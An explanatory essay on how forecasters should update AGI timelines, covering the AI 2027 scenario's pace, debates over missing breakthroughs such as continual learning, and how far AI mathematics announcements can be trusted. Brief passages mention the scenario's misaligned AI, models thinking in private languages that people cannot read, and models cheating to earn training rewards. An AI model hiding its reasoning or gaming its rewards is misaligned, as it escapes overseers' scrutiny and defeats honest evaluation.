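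Listing gaps lets a forecaster say which one an announcement closes, but the time estimates are uncertain. The group took its speed-ups from surveys and rough calculations, and Lifland says the human-only times were even rougher, partly because it's hard to know how to ask anyone about them. A forecaster also has to decide whether researchers will work on the gaps one after another or at the same time. If they work on them at the same time, the date depends on the slowest gap, so closing any other gap early doesn't change it.

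### The early-or-late rule

In all these cases, a forecaster can compare the arrival of an expected advance with the date and probability she had given it, and move her forecast only by the difference.

Suppose a forecaster expects continual learning in 2029 and AGI three years later, in 2032. If continual learning arrives in 2028, she should now expect AGI in 2031, still three years later. If it arrives in 2029, her forecast should stay the same, however much attention the announcement gets. An arrival one year early should move her forecast by less than a full year if something else might delay AGI anyway. For example, if she thinks there is only a 50% chance that continual learning is what holds up AGI, her average date should become about six months earlier.

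Real forecasters spread their expectations over several years. Our forecaster starts with a 40 per cent estimate that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031. The table shows how her estimate changes depending on which of five years continual learning arrives in, assuming no other news surprises her.

| Year continual learning arrives | Chance she gave that year | Forecast at the start of the year | Forecast after it arrives | Net change from 40% |
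|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| 2028 | 20% | 37% | 55% | +15 points |
| 2029 | 40% | 31% | 40% | none |
| 2030 | 20% | 20% | 25% | −15 points |
| 2031 | 10% | 10% | 10% | −30 points |

If the advance comes a year early, in 2028, her forecast rises from 40 to 55 per cent. If it comes on time, her forecast ends at 40, as the rule requires. Two quiet years will have lowered it to 31 by then, so it rises nine points on the day of the announcement. This restores what the quiet years removed. She would be overreacting to something she had expected if she had stayed at 40 through 2027 and 2028 and then added nine points. If the advance comes a year late, her forecast also rises on the day, from 20 to 25 per cent, but it remains below 40 because the delay has made an early date less likely.

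The rule also applies to an advance's size. If neuralese arrived on time but improved models twice as much as the forecaster assumed, the extra improvement would still be news.

In early 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked what had become of the AI 2027 scenario's prediction that Agent-2 would be learning continually in January 2027. Evidently it was Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, who replied that he now expected continual learning to be mostly solved by perhaps January 2029 or 2030, probably shortly before AGI. Some Anthropic employees had recently claimed that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. He thought they were probably wrong, but said that if they were right, events would be "exactly on track" for AI 2027 instead of about two years behind. He had therefore said beforehand that a breakthrough two to four years earlier than he expected would shorten his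 forecast by about two years. The same breakthrough in 2029 would hardly have changed his forecast, which already counted on it around then.

### One path among many

A scenario gives dates without probabilities, so the rule can't be applied to it directly. AI 2027 is presented as one of many possible futures, and Lifland told AXRP that the team had wanted it to be as plausible as possible while still going into detail. These aims conflict, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely. For example, the team had to choose particular goals for the misaligned AI, and Lifland recalled giving that choice a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

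A scenario's authors may leave out a breakthrough even if they think some such surprise is more likely than not. Lifland considers an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, even though it has a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once over two years. Lifland suspects the authors should have included more such events.

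The objection is therefore right about scenarios, and it changes how their readers should respond when a prediction comes true. Suppose a reader gave neuralese a 40 per cent chance of arriving by April 2027. She puts AGI by 2030 at 50 per cent if it does and 35 per cent if it does not, so her overall forecast is 41 per cent. If neuralese arrives on the date given in AI 2027, she should still add nine points, because her forecast had only partly counted on it.

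The scenario's authors would have a similar reason to shorten their forecasts. Their medians were later than 2027, so an advance that arrived on the scenario's timetable would be early compared with their full forecasts. They were also very unsure about 2027, and thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they had written. Applying the rule requires the authors' probability for each advance, which the scenario doesn't include.

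### The risk of a stall

Expected advances can also matter when a trend continues only because researchers keep finding new methods. Each new method then removes some of the risk that progress will stall, even if it leaves the trend unchanged.

A reader commenting on Greenblatt's Redwood Research post made a strong version of this argument. The reader wrote that larger initial training runs had stopped producing gains, and that progress had since come from reasoning, agents and more reinforcement learning, most of which were also levelling off. The reader expected a plateau by the end of 2025 unless there was another breakthrough in architecture. The plateau did not come by then, but the reasoning could still be sound.

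Suppose a milestone is ten doublings of the time horizon away. At four months per doubling, the wait is 40 months. Suppose also that without a new method the doubling time will lengthen to a year after the first 24 months. Six doublings will be complete by then and the other four will take 48 months, for a total of 72 months. A forecaster who is 75 per cent sure that the new method will come has an average wait of 48 months. If she learns today that it has come, her average falls to 40, so an advance that merely keeps the doubling time at four months shortens her forecast by eight months. If she had been 95 per cent sure, it would have shortened her forecast by less than two months.

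So the early-or-late rule still holds, as long as the forecaster gave some probability to a stall. Someone who simply extended the line to the milestone assumed no stall, so her forecast was 40 months all along. If she now shortens it out of relief, she will be correcting for a doubt it never included.

Greenblatt, for example, expects that an unsurprising 2026 would move his dates for powerful AI slightly later. It would also make him more confident that current methods will keep working, which would push him towards expecting them to produce powerful AI within 15 years, and probably within ten. Continued progress would make both very early and very late dates less likely, so his median might hardly change.

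A known weakness can also stall progress later. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead suggested that the main limit on automating programming might become AI's judgement and its alignment with what people want, rather than its technical skill. These problems had already reduced how much AI helped programmers, so in one sense the trend included them. But if developers can't improve judgement as quickly as technical skill, weak judgement will hold progress back more and more. An advance in judgement might then be valuable even if it left the trend unchanged, because without it the trend would have flattened.

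### Saying "already counted" afterwards

A forecaster who didn't say beforehand which advances she expected can claim to have expected any breakthrough. She never has to change her forecast, and nobody can show that she was wrong. Hindsight makes this worse, because advances look more predictable once they have happened.

A forecaster who says she already counted on an advance can show this only with a record made beforehand. The record should include what would count as the advance, how likely she thinks it is by a given date, and what she would forecast with and without it. Few published forecasts include all of this. By the AI Futures Project's own account, a scenario that one of its authors wrote in August 2021 predicted the rise of written-out reasoning and of spending more computing power on each answer. That author can fairly claim to have expected something like o1, but most people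 who called it predictable in late 2024 can't.

AI 2027 names and dates its advances but is less strict about what would count as achieving them. It says that if neuralese doesn't arrive, companies may instead train models to think in artificial languages that people can't easily read, which would serve the same purpose in the story. That substitution is reasonable in a scenario about whether humans can follow an AI's thoughts, but it is too loose for judging a forecast of research progress, because a model with its own private shorthand would still be limited in how much each token can carry. The online learning in the January entry is also loosely defined. A company could truthfully announce it after retraining a model every day on new data, which is much easier than building one that learns a job as a person does.

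Trend forecasts make it easier to check whether a forecaster had counted on an advance, because she has published a trend line. She can claim that she had if the measure stays near the line after the advance, but not if it rises clearly above it. This test works only if she keeps the original line, since redrawing it after each new model would make every advance look expected.

Greenblatt asked Anthropic for a record of this sort. He could find only one prediction that would test the company's forecast before its powerful AI was due. Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt thought the share of code was a poor test, so he wrote his own month-by-month account of what Anthropic would have to expect and compared it with his own predictions for 2026. He expected December 2026 to look like March 2026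 in the Anthropic account, so people could begin to settle a disagreement about 2027 a year earlier.

### How AI 2027 has kept pace

AI 2027 gave dates, so people could check its pace against events. In late 2025, Greenblatt judged that the world in October was about four months behind the scenario, at the point it had placed in June. The scenario had AI speeding up algorithmic research by about 25 per cent that month, well above his own estimate.

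When the authors updated their grading in August 2026, they found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. If it continued at 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, Kokotajlo calculated, it would arrive in early 2028. They thought the section on early 2026, which describes AI taking over much of the coding, had been very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, at least according to the survey they had chosen to measure it.

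The forecasters graded their own predictions and had some freedom over what to include. They dropped some predictions for 2025 from the new assessment and left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of data. But a result of 70 to 90 per cent is not especially flattering, and Greenblatt, who was sceptical of very early dates, had also judged that events were only a few months behind.

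The two assessments can be combined, with some caution because they used different methods. By August 2026 the scenario was 16 months old, and progress at 75 per cent of its pace leaves events four months behind. Greenblatt had put the delay at four months the previous October. So the world may have started behind the scenario and then kept pace with it, instead of falling steadily further back. This has some support from the scenario's authors, who now think that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they assumed when they wrote the opening.

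The difference affects when the scenario's breakthroughs are due. If events stay four months behind, the advances of March 2027 should come in about July. If events keep running at 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 stretch to nearly 31, and the advances should come in about November. Under these corrections, neuralese in March 2027 would be four to eight months early, even though it would match the published date. These dates are rough, because the grading measures the overall pace of events, and a single research idea can easily arrive a year before or after the surrounding trend suggests.

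## When an advance might supply a missing piece

Some people think today's methods will never reach general AI, however far companies scale them up, because the methods lack one or more essential ideas. A forecaster who agrees should mostly ignore new records on tests, since a system can break records without any of those ideas. But if researchers find one of the missing ideas, she may have to move her forecast years earlier.

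### What present systems may lack

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds a mild version of this view. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him saying in January that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and better long-term planning. He has also complained that current systems are inconsistent, very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

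Hassabis thought that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. He was certain that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI, which he put five to ten years away. By his demanding definition, AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, and he would add physical skill. By May he may have become slightly more hopeful about existing methods. *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of two interviews from that month, reports second-hand that he saw a 50% chance that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs.

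Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is more dismissive of language models. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander counts him among the sceptics who think the field took a wrong turn with language models and the transformer. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, so on his view researchers have to replace the transformer, which dates from 2017, but can keep much of what came before it. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagreed with LeCun's view that language models are a dead end.

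Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a more pessimistic argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. He thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found the ones behind the human mind through an enormous search, and people have rediscovered few of them. He also doesn't think language models have absorbed these ideas from their training text. Mathematicians, for example, publish their proofs but leave out nearly all the false starts and small mental steps that led to them.

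He is most concerned with where concepts come from. A child works out what a chair is largely by herself and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model copies the concept from people who already had it. He gave the leading companies' existing work less than a 4 per cent chance of producing AGI by 2030.

Benson-Tilsen also gives a reason for reacting less to impressive results. When a language model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people conclude that the model is more general than they thought. He says they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. A forecaster who draws only the first conclusion will shorten her timeline too much.

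Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, expects the biggest jump of all. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models don't have. His evidence is that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times, that the instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and that the same design let humans invent farming, science and rockets. He expects a new kind of AI, based on a similar algorithm, in "probably 5–25 years".

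Byrnes thinks that once that new kind of AI does anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. He says AI 2027 assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Even at the top of his range, a team of 30 could finish in a year, so someone who shared his view might have to cut her forecast from decades to months because of a single result. She might also miss that result, because he expects the work to come from researchers experimenting with small models, and thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system as capable as a person.

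Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely leap ahead because of an idea that someone could have had many years earlier, though he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. The brain shows that some compact learning method can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models can't reach it by another route. Byrnes says in the essay that they can't, but he doesn't argue for it. Progress in language models doesn't seem to have changed his view much. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still discussed brain-like AGI as a qualitatively different next generation, although his interviewer had been surprised by the abilities of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

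### Results that would count

A forecaster who believes that something is missing should be able to say what result would show that researchers had found it, or that AI never needed it. Alexander's short account of LeCun's position doesn't include such a result, but the others have each suggested at least one.

Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

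- come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of 2025 after training on 300 times less data

He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He had in mind a model that learns from about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40. This is the easiest of the three to check, because a laboratory can count its training data.

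Demski already saw some progress on it. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained transformers on roughly as much language as a person learns from, and reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This persuaded Demski that the need for vast amounts of data was not a fundamental limit. Benson-Tilsen replied that he didn't see the relevance, since GPT-2 was much worse than current models. The contest's budgets were small, so its results leave open whether a larger effort could reach GPT-4's level with the same amount of text.

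Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis has suggested testing a model's creativity by training it on nothing later than about 1911. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so a model that arrived at the theory by itself would have shown the kind of invention Hassabis means. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in 2026 would not count as this kind of invention, because people had already posed the question. The test would be more informative if the model passed than if it failed. Much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a failure might show only that the model had too little training text.

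Byrnes proposed a similar experiment in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Developers would remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context window and ask it questions that go beyond those books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

Byrnes's reason is that a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) do not change as it reads. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. He thinks building up this chain of concepts from nothing takes more steps than a model's layers allow for each token. Writing notes would not help, because the model would read them with the same unchanged weights. A student who works through the book for several weeks changes her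 brain, so sentences that once meant nothing to her begin to make sense.

One critic replied that a model's notes could be better than a textbook, since reinforcement learning might teach the model to write explanations that its early layers can quickly use. The critic added that automating AI research might not require learning a new field, because models already know the relevant statistics and computer science. The second reply matters more for forecasts because, even if Byrnes is right about what language models can't learn, they could still automate AI research and then help remove that limit.

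Another reader found Byrnes's argument convincing but asked whether it would still hold if models used something like neuralese. Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. It would be expensive because developers would have to train a large model from scratch on worse data.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) thinks that language models are good at recall and step-by-step logic but terrible at the unconscious leaps behind clever jokes and scientific breakthroughs, and that superintelligence will need a different architecture. He gave a deadline, which makes it easier to check whether he was wrong. He predicted that by the end of 2027, people would broadly acknowledge that language models were reaching a plateau, and AI would not have substantially sped up software projects.

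With a year to go, both predictions look doubtful. Epoch AI's index was still rising quickly in mid-2026, and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed at AI companies. But Lunt could still be right about the architecture even if the plateau prediction is wrong, since a model can make programmers much faster without producing original ideas.

### The case that nothing large is missing

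Demski began the debate with Benson-Tilsen by giving about a 50 per cent chance of self-improving general AI by around 2030. He was impressed that companies changed their training methods when making models bigger was no longer enough. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write down in quantity. In late 2022, ChatGPT added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024, reasoning models learned from problems whose answers a computer can check, and such problems can be harder than any that people can solve.

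He compared each remaining weakness to a mole in a game of whack-a-mole. Developers can keep trying to fix a weakness until they succeed, because a failed attempt wastes only time and money. They also don't need to fix every weakness themselves, as long as AI becomes good enough at research to fix the rest.

By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30 per cent. Training methods had changed only about once every two years, so he expected just one or two more changes before AI became a major help with research, and he wasn't sure that would be enough. He would have given no more than a 10 per cent chance if companies only trained larger models, so even though he was defending short timelines, he was relying mostly on new methods.

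Around the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that scaling up existing methods could probably automate most research engineering. He thought full automation would probably need some qualitatively different components, but that AI might help researchers find them quickly. He also doubted that these components would look much more like a breakthrough than putting a language model in an agent loop, a program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action and carries it out. If he is right, forecasters who wait for a famous breakthrough before shortening their timelines will shorten them too late.

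A sceptic in the same exchange objected that making engineers ten times as fast might only double what researchers achieve. Greenblatt himself later estimated a 70 per cent speed-up in overall progress, which gives this objection some support. This weakens his case that any missing components would arrive quickly, but not his point that they might look unremarkable.

People with short timelines also allow for a missing piece. Lunt points out that AI 2027 gave a 30 per cent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would be a scientific problem and not just an engineering one. It guessed that this step would then take human researchers five years. Lunt dismisses both numbers as intuition, which is fair, but he admits that his own forecast also rests on intuition.

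Alexander argues that even if AGI requires new ideas, that might not delay it. Companies have little reason to risk money on a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out published proposals, and then progress will resume. For this to happen, one of those proposals must be good enough. Byrnes doubts that, because decades of work and billions of dollars have not yet revealed how the cortex learns. If Alexander is right, a stall should lengthen a forecast by no more than a few months.

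### Waiting for several advances

A simple model shows how much the arrival of one piece should change a forecast. AGI needs n more advances, researchers can look for each only after finding the one before, and advances arrive at random at an average rate of r a year. Each takes 1/r years on average, so the expected wait is

n/r years

If AGI needs three more advances, and they arrive at random once every four years on average, the expected wait is 12 years. When one arrives, the expected wait falls to eight. If a year passes without one, the expected wait is still 12 years, because time spent waiting doesn't make a random arrival more likely. The expected date of AGI therefore moves a year later.

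These changes cancel on average, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The chance of an advance in any month is about 2 per cent (one in 48), and an advance removes 48 months from the wait. Each month, then, the possibility of an advance shortens the wait by an average of one month, which exactly offsets the month that has passed.

Researchers may also be able to look for several pieces at once. If there are two, each with an average wait of four years, the first will arrive after two years on average, because either could come first. The other will then take another four years on average, so the expected wait for both is six years. When the first piece arrives, the expected remaining wait falls by only two years, to four. The table compares the two arrangements, with an average wait of four years for each piece.

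| Pieces still missing | Expected wait, one after another | Chance of all within five years | Expected wait, all at once | Chance of all within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 years | 13% | 7.3 years | 36% |
| 2 | 8 years | 36% | 6 years | 51% |
| 1 | 4 years | 71% | 4 years | 71% |

If researchers look for the three pieces one after another, finding each one shortens the expected wait by four years. If they look for all three at once, finding the first shortens it by only 1.3 years, the second by two and the last by four, because the total wait depends on the slowest search. Companies already work on memory, planning and continual learning at the same time, so a forecaster who thinks these are the missing pieces should shorten their forecast moderately when the first is found. Someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's view may expect each deep idea to build on the one before, and should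 shorten their forecast more.

A forecast also has to include the time needed to turn the last idea into a working system. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Astral Codex Ten argues that companies spent most of that time scaling up and already have the computing power to do it faster next time. Adding a fixed delay lengthens every wait in the table but doesn't change how many years each arrival saves.

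Alexander estimates the wait for the next large advance from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. If the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years. He thinks the real waits will be shorter because the field now has far more researchers.

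Alexander's argument works best against people who think only one such advance is missing. If advances arrive at a steady rate of one every nine years, the chance of at least one within three years is 28 per cent, close to his figure, but the chance of at least two is under 5 per cent. His estimate therefore gives little reason to expect AGI soon if AGI needs several advances, as Benson-Tilsen believes.

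### Doubt about the number and the rate

Nobody knows how many advances AGI still needs (n) or how often they come (r), and the arrival of one is evidence about both. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs three advances in sequence but thinks they are equally likely to come every two years or every eight. Her expected wait is 15 years, the average of six and 24.

If the first advance arrives after only one year, she should become 73 per cent confident in the faster rate. Her expected wait for the other two is then about seven years. It would have been ten if she had counted the advance but learned nothing about the rate. If the first year passes without an advance, her confidence in the faster rate falls to 41 per cent and her expected date moves 2.7 years later, rather than the one year it would move if she learned nothing about the rate.

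The early-or-late rule applies here too. After eight years without an advance, she would be almost sure of the slower rate and expect to wait another 23 years. An advance would then cut the remaining wait to 14 years, but she would still expect AGI 22 years after she began, rather than the 15 she originally expected.

If a forecaster is unsure how many pieces are missing, an advance can shorten her forecast at first and later lengthen it. Another forecaster is sure that advances come every four years on average, but thinks AGI is equally likely to need one or four more. She expects to wait 10 years. When an advance arrives, there is an even chance that it was the last one needed, so her expected wait falls to six years. If companies then build it into their best models and still don't have AGI, she learns that three more are needed, and her expected wait rises to 12 years, two more than before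 the advance, even though it did supply a missing piece.

An advance might also turn out to be unnecessary. Someone could read the even odds attributed to Hassabis as a 50 per cent chance that AGI needs no more breakthroughs, a 25 per cent chance that it needs one and a 25 per cent chance that it needs two. If a breakthrough takes four years, the expected delay from missing breakthroughs is three years. If one arrived now, the expected delay would fall to one year. That saves two years instead of four because there was an even chance that AGI didn't need the breakthrough.

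The model also helps locate where Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree. If changes of training method come every two years on average, there is a 92 per cent chance of at least one in five years and a 71 per cent chance of at least two. Demski's 30 per cent must therefore come mostly from doubt about whether one or two changes would be enough for AGI. If AGI needed five, the chance of getting them all in that time would be about 11 per cent.

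But Benson-Tilsen wouldn't count these changes of training method as pieces. He thinks a researcher usually has none of the necessary ideas in a lifetime, or one with luck, and that AI companies are mostly working on something else. Combining Benson-Tilsen's number ("several") with Demski's rate ("every two years") would therefore produce a forecast that neither of them believes.

### Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

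Continual learning is the missing piece people name most often. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models stop learning when their training ends. Someone who explains her company's accounts to a model on Monday may have to explain them again on Tuesday, unless the system saved notes.

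Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to make models learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Dario Amodei said in August that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In December, Patel still thought models lacked abilities they needed to be useful across the economy, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he expected AGI "in the next decade or two".

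The obvious solution is to keep training the model on whatever it encounters at work, but training a neural network on something new tends to damage what it already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers also have to decide which parts of a long working session are worth learning from.

Academic research has mostly dealt with the narrower task of teaching a model to recognise new categories without forgetting the old ones. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that current methods often fail on other problems, including some in robotics. Infinite Faculty also argues that the field concentrated on the wrong problems. A new record on the traditional tests is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent will soon be able to learn a job.

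For language models, the simplest substitute is to save notes and put them back into the context window later. Deployed assistants already do things like this. Kantrowitz quotes Hassabis calling Google's Personal Intelligence, released in January 2026, the "first baby steps" towards a model that learns about its user. He wanted something deeper than keeping a person's data in the context window, but said a technique for changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet". The simpler approach is limited partly by space, since a million tokens can hold only about 20 minutes of live video, according to the Chinese summary of his May interviews.

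Other methods do change weights. In February 2026 the company Sakana published Doc-to-LoRA, which stores new information in a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter. Developers normally train an adapter on new material for many steps. Sakana instead trained a second neural network to read the material and produce the adapter immediately. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post found this especially promising, but Byrnes didn't think it counted as real continual learning. Sakana released it as research, and storing new information quickly is still far from getting steadily better at a job over several months.

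In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights as it reads, having been trained beforehand to learn well from those adjustments. Developers could also use reinforcement learning to reward models for completing tasks they can do only by learning along the way. This is expensive and requires tasks on which the model can't earn the reward by cheating. In July 2026, Wiblin still knew of no real progress, though companies may have had unpublished results.

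People would interpret even a clear success differently. If a company showed a deployed model getting better at an accounting job for six months by changing its own weights, without losing other skills, Patel would have to shorten his timeline a great deal, since the company would have removed what he considers a major bottleneck. Hassabis would have one of the one or two breakthroughs he thinks are missing. Byrnes would want to know whether the model could learn a subject like linear algebra from scratch. Benson-Tilsen might hardly react, because he has already said that a language model in constant training would still be slow to form new concepts, and a system that keeps learning for years can still need thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from three.

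## How far an announcement can be trusted

If a company announced tomorrow that its model could learn a job over several months, a forecaster would have to decide how much of the announcement to believe. Four checks separate the claim from a change in her forecast:

- whether the result is true
- whether the method in the announcement caused it
- whether the method still helps in much larger models
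- whether it carries over to the work that limits progress

She doesn't have to finish the checks before she moves her forecast. Suppose she would put AGI by 2030 at 50 per cent if the claim holds and 29 per cent if it doesn't, and thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of holding. Her forecast after the announcement should be

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 29% = 37.4%

If the forecaster had given a method like this a 5 per cent chance of existing, her forecast before the announcement was about 30 per cent. The news raises it by about seven points, compared with 20 if she fully believed the announcement.

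She could be fairly confident about each check and still give the claim only a 40 per cent chance of passing them all. She might give it a 90 per cent chance of being true, then 80 per cent for cause, 70 for scale and 80 for transfer, each assuming that it passed the earlier checks. Multiplying these gives about 40 per cent. The table shows how her forecast rises as the claim passes each check.

| Checks passed so far | Chance that the whole claim holds | AGI by 2030 |
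|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 37.4% |
| Truth | 45% | 38.4% |
| Truth and cause | 56% | 40.8% |
| Truth, cause and scale | 80% | 45.8% |
| All four | 100% | 50% |

Newspapers mostly report whether a result is true, but in this example confirmation adds only one point to the forecaster's estimate because she already expected it. A successful test in a large model adds five points. Real claims often hold up only in part. For example, a method said to double training speed might increase it by only a tenth. She would therefore also need forecasts for partial successes like this.

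### Mathematics claims and their proofs

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts.

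A forecaster who had shortened her timeline because GPT-5 was said to be doing original mathematics should have fully reversed that change when the claim was corrected. But the correction was only weak evidence that AI would not do such work soon. Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

OpenAI made a much larger claim on 8 September 2026, and this time it published a proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to the proof, a smooth fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in a finite time. The institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claimed to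 have solved the two that amount to a disproof, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports.

OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The code compiled, and mathematicians soon broadly agreed the result was correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They had much more trouble with the 166-page paper, which several found almost unreadable.

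A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code did not match the paper. Its example is a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorises the expression wrongly. When a user asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a different proof with the right factors. Lean accepted the new proof, which confirmed the statement but not the original argument.

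OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives in one estimate where the code uses five, and the code proves another estimate by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem is therefore very probably true. The paper still needs ordinary peer review, but that matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from it than to forecasters estimating what the model can do.

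On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family roughly corresponds to one problem, the published results cover about 9 per cent of the problems, though the model may also have solved others that OpenAI thought too minor to include.

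Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the first failures to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean.

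By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Few people have read most of the manuscripts closely, so the three withdrawals are weak evidence of the final error rate.

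Most of these errors hardly matter to a forecast of AI progress, which needs only a rough count of correct results, though they matter to a mathematician who wants to use a particular theorem. If the 42 per cent applies evenly to the 372 families, about 156 have a computer-checked main result. Even if every other proof failed, a model that settled a hundred or more open questions in one evaluation would be far beyond anything available a year earlier.

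The Lean check also does not establish whether the theorem matches the announcement. In October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Proving its existence is part of another Clay problem. Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this weaker kind of existence proof. If he is right, the theorem is true but OpenAI overstated it.

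Outsiders can quickly check an announced proof when they have agreed on the formal statement in advance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, and two Lean organisations certified it the next day. They used independent tools to confirm that his theorem matched the version already in Lean's shared library, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No comparable procedure exists for checking a company's claims about how it trained a model.

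### What produced the result

A correct proof doesn't show how much help the model had in finding it. Before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster told NPR that he believed OpenAI had been tipped off to their approach. OpenAI denied using the pair's prompts or proofs, but The Pioneer reports that the company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If the model began with a good hint, the result is weaker evidence that AI can work out for itself how to approach a hard problem.

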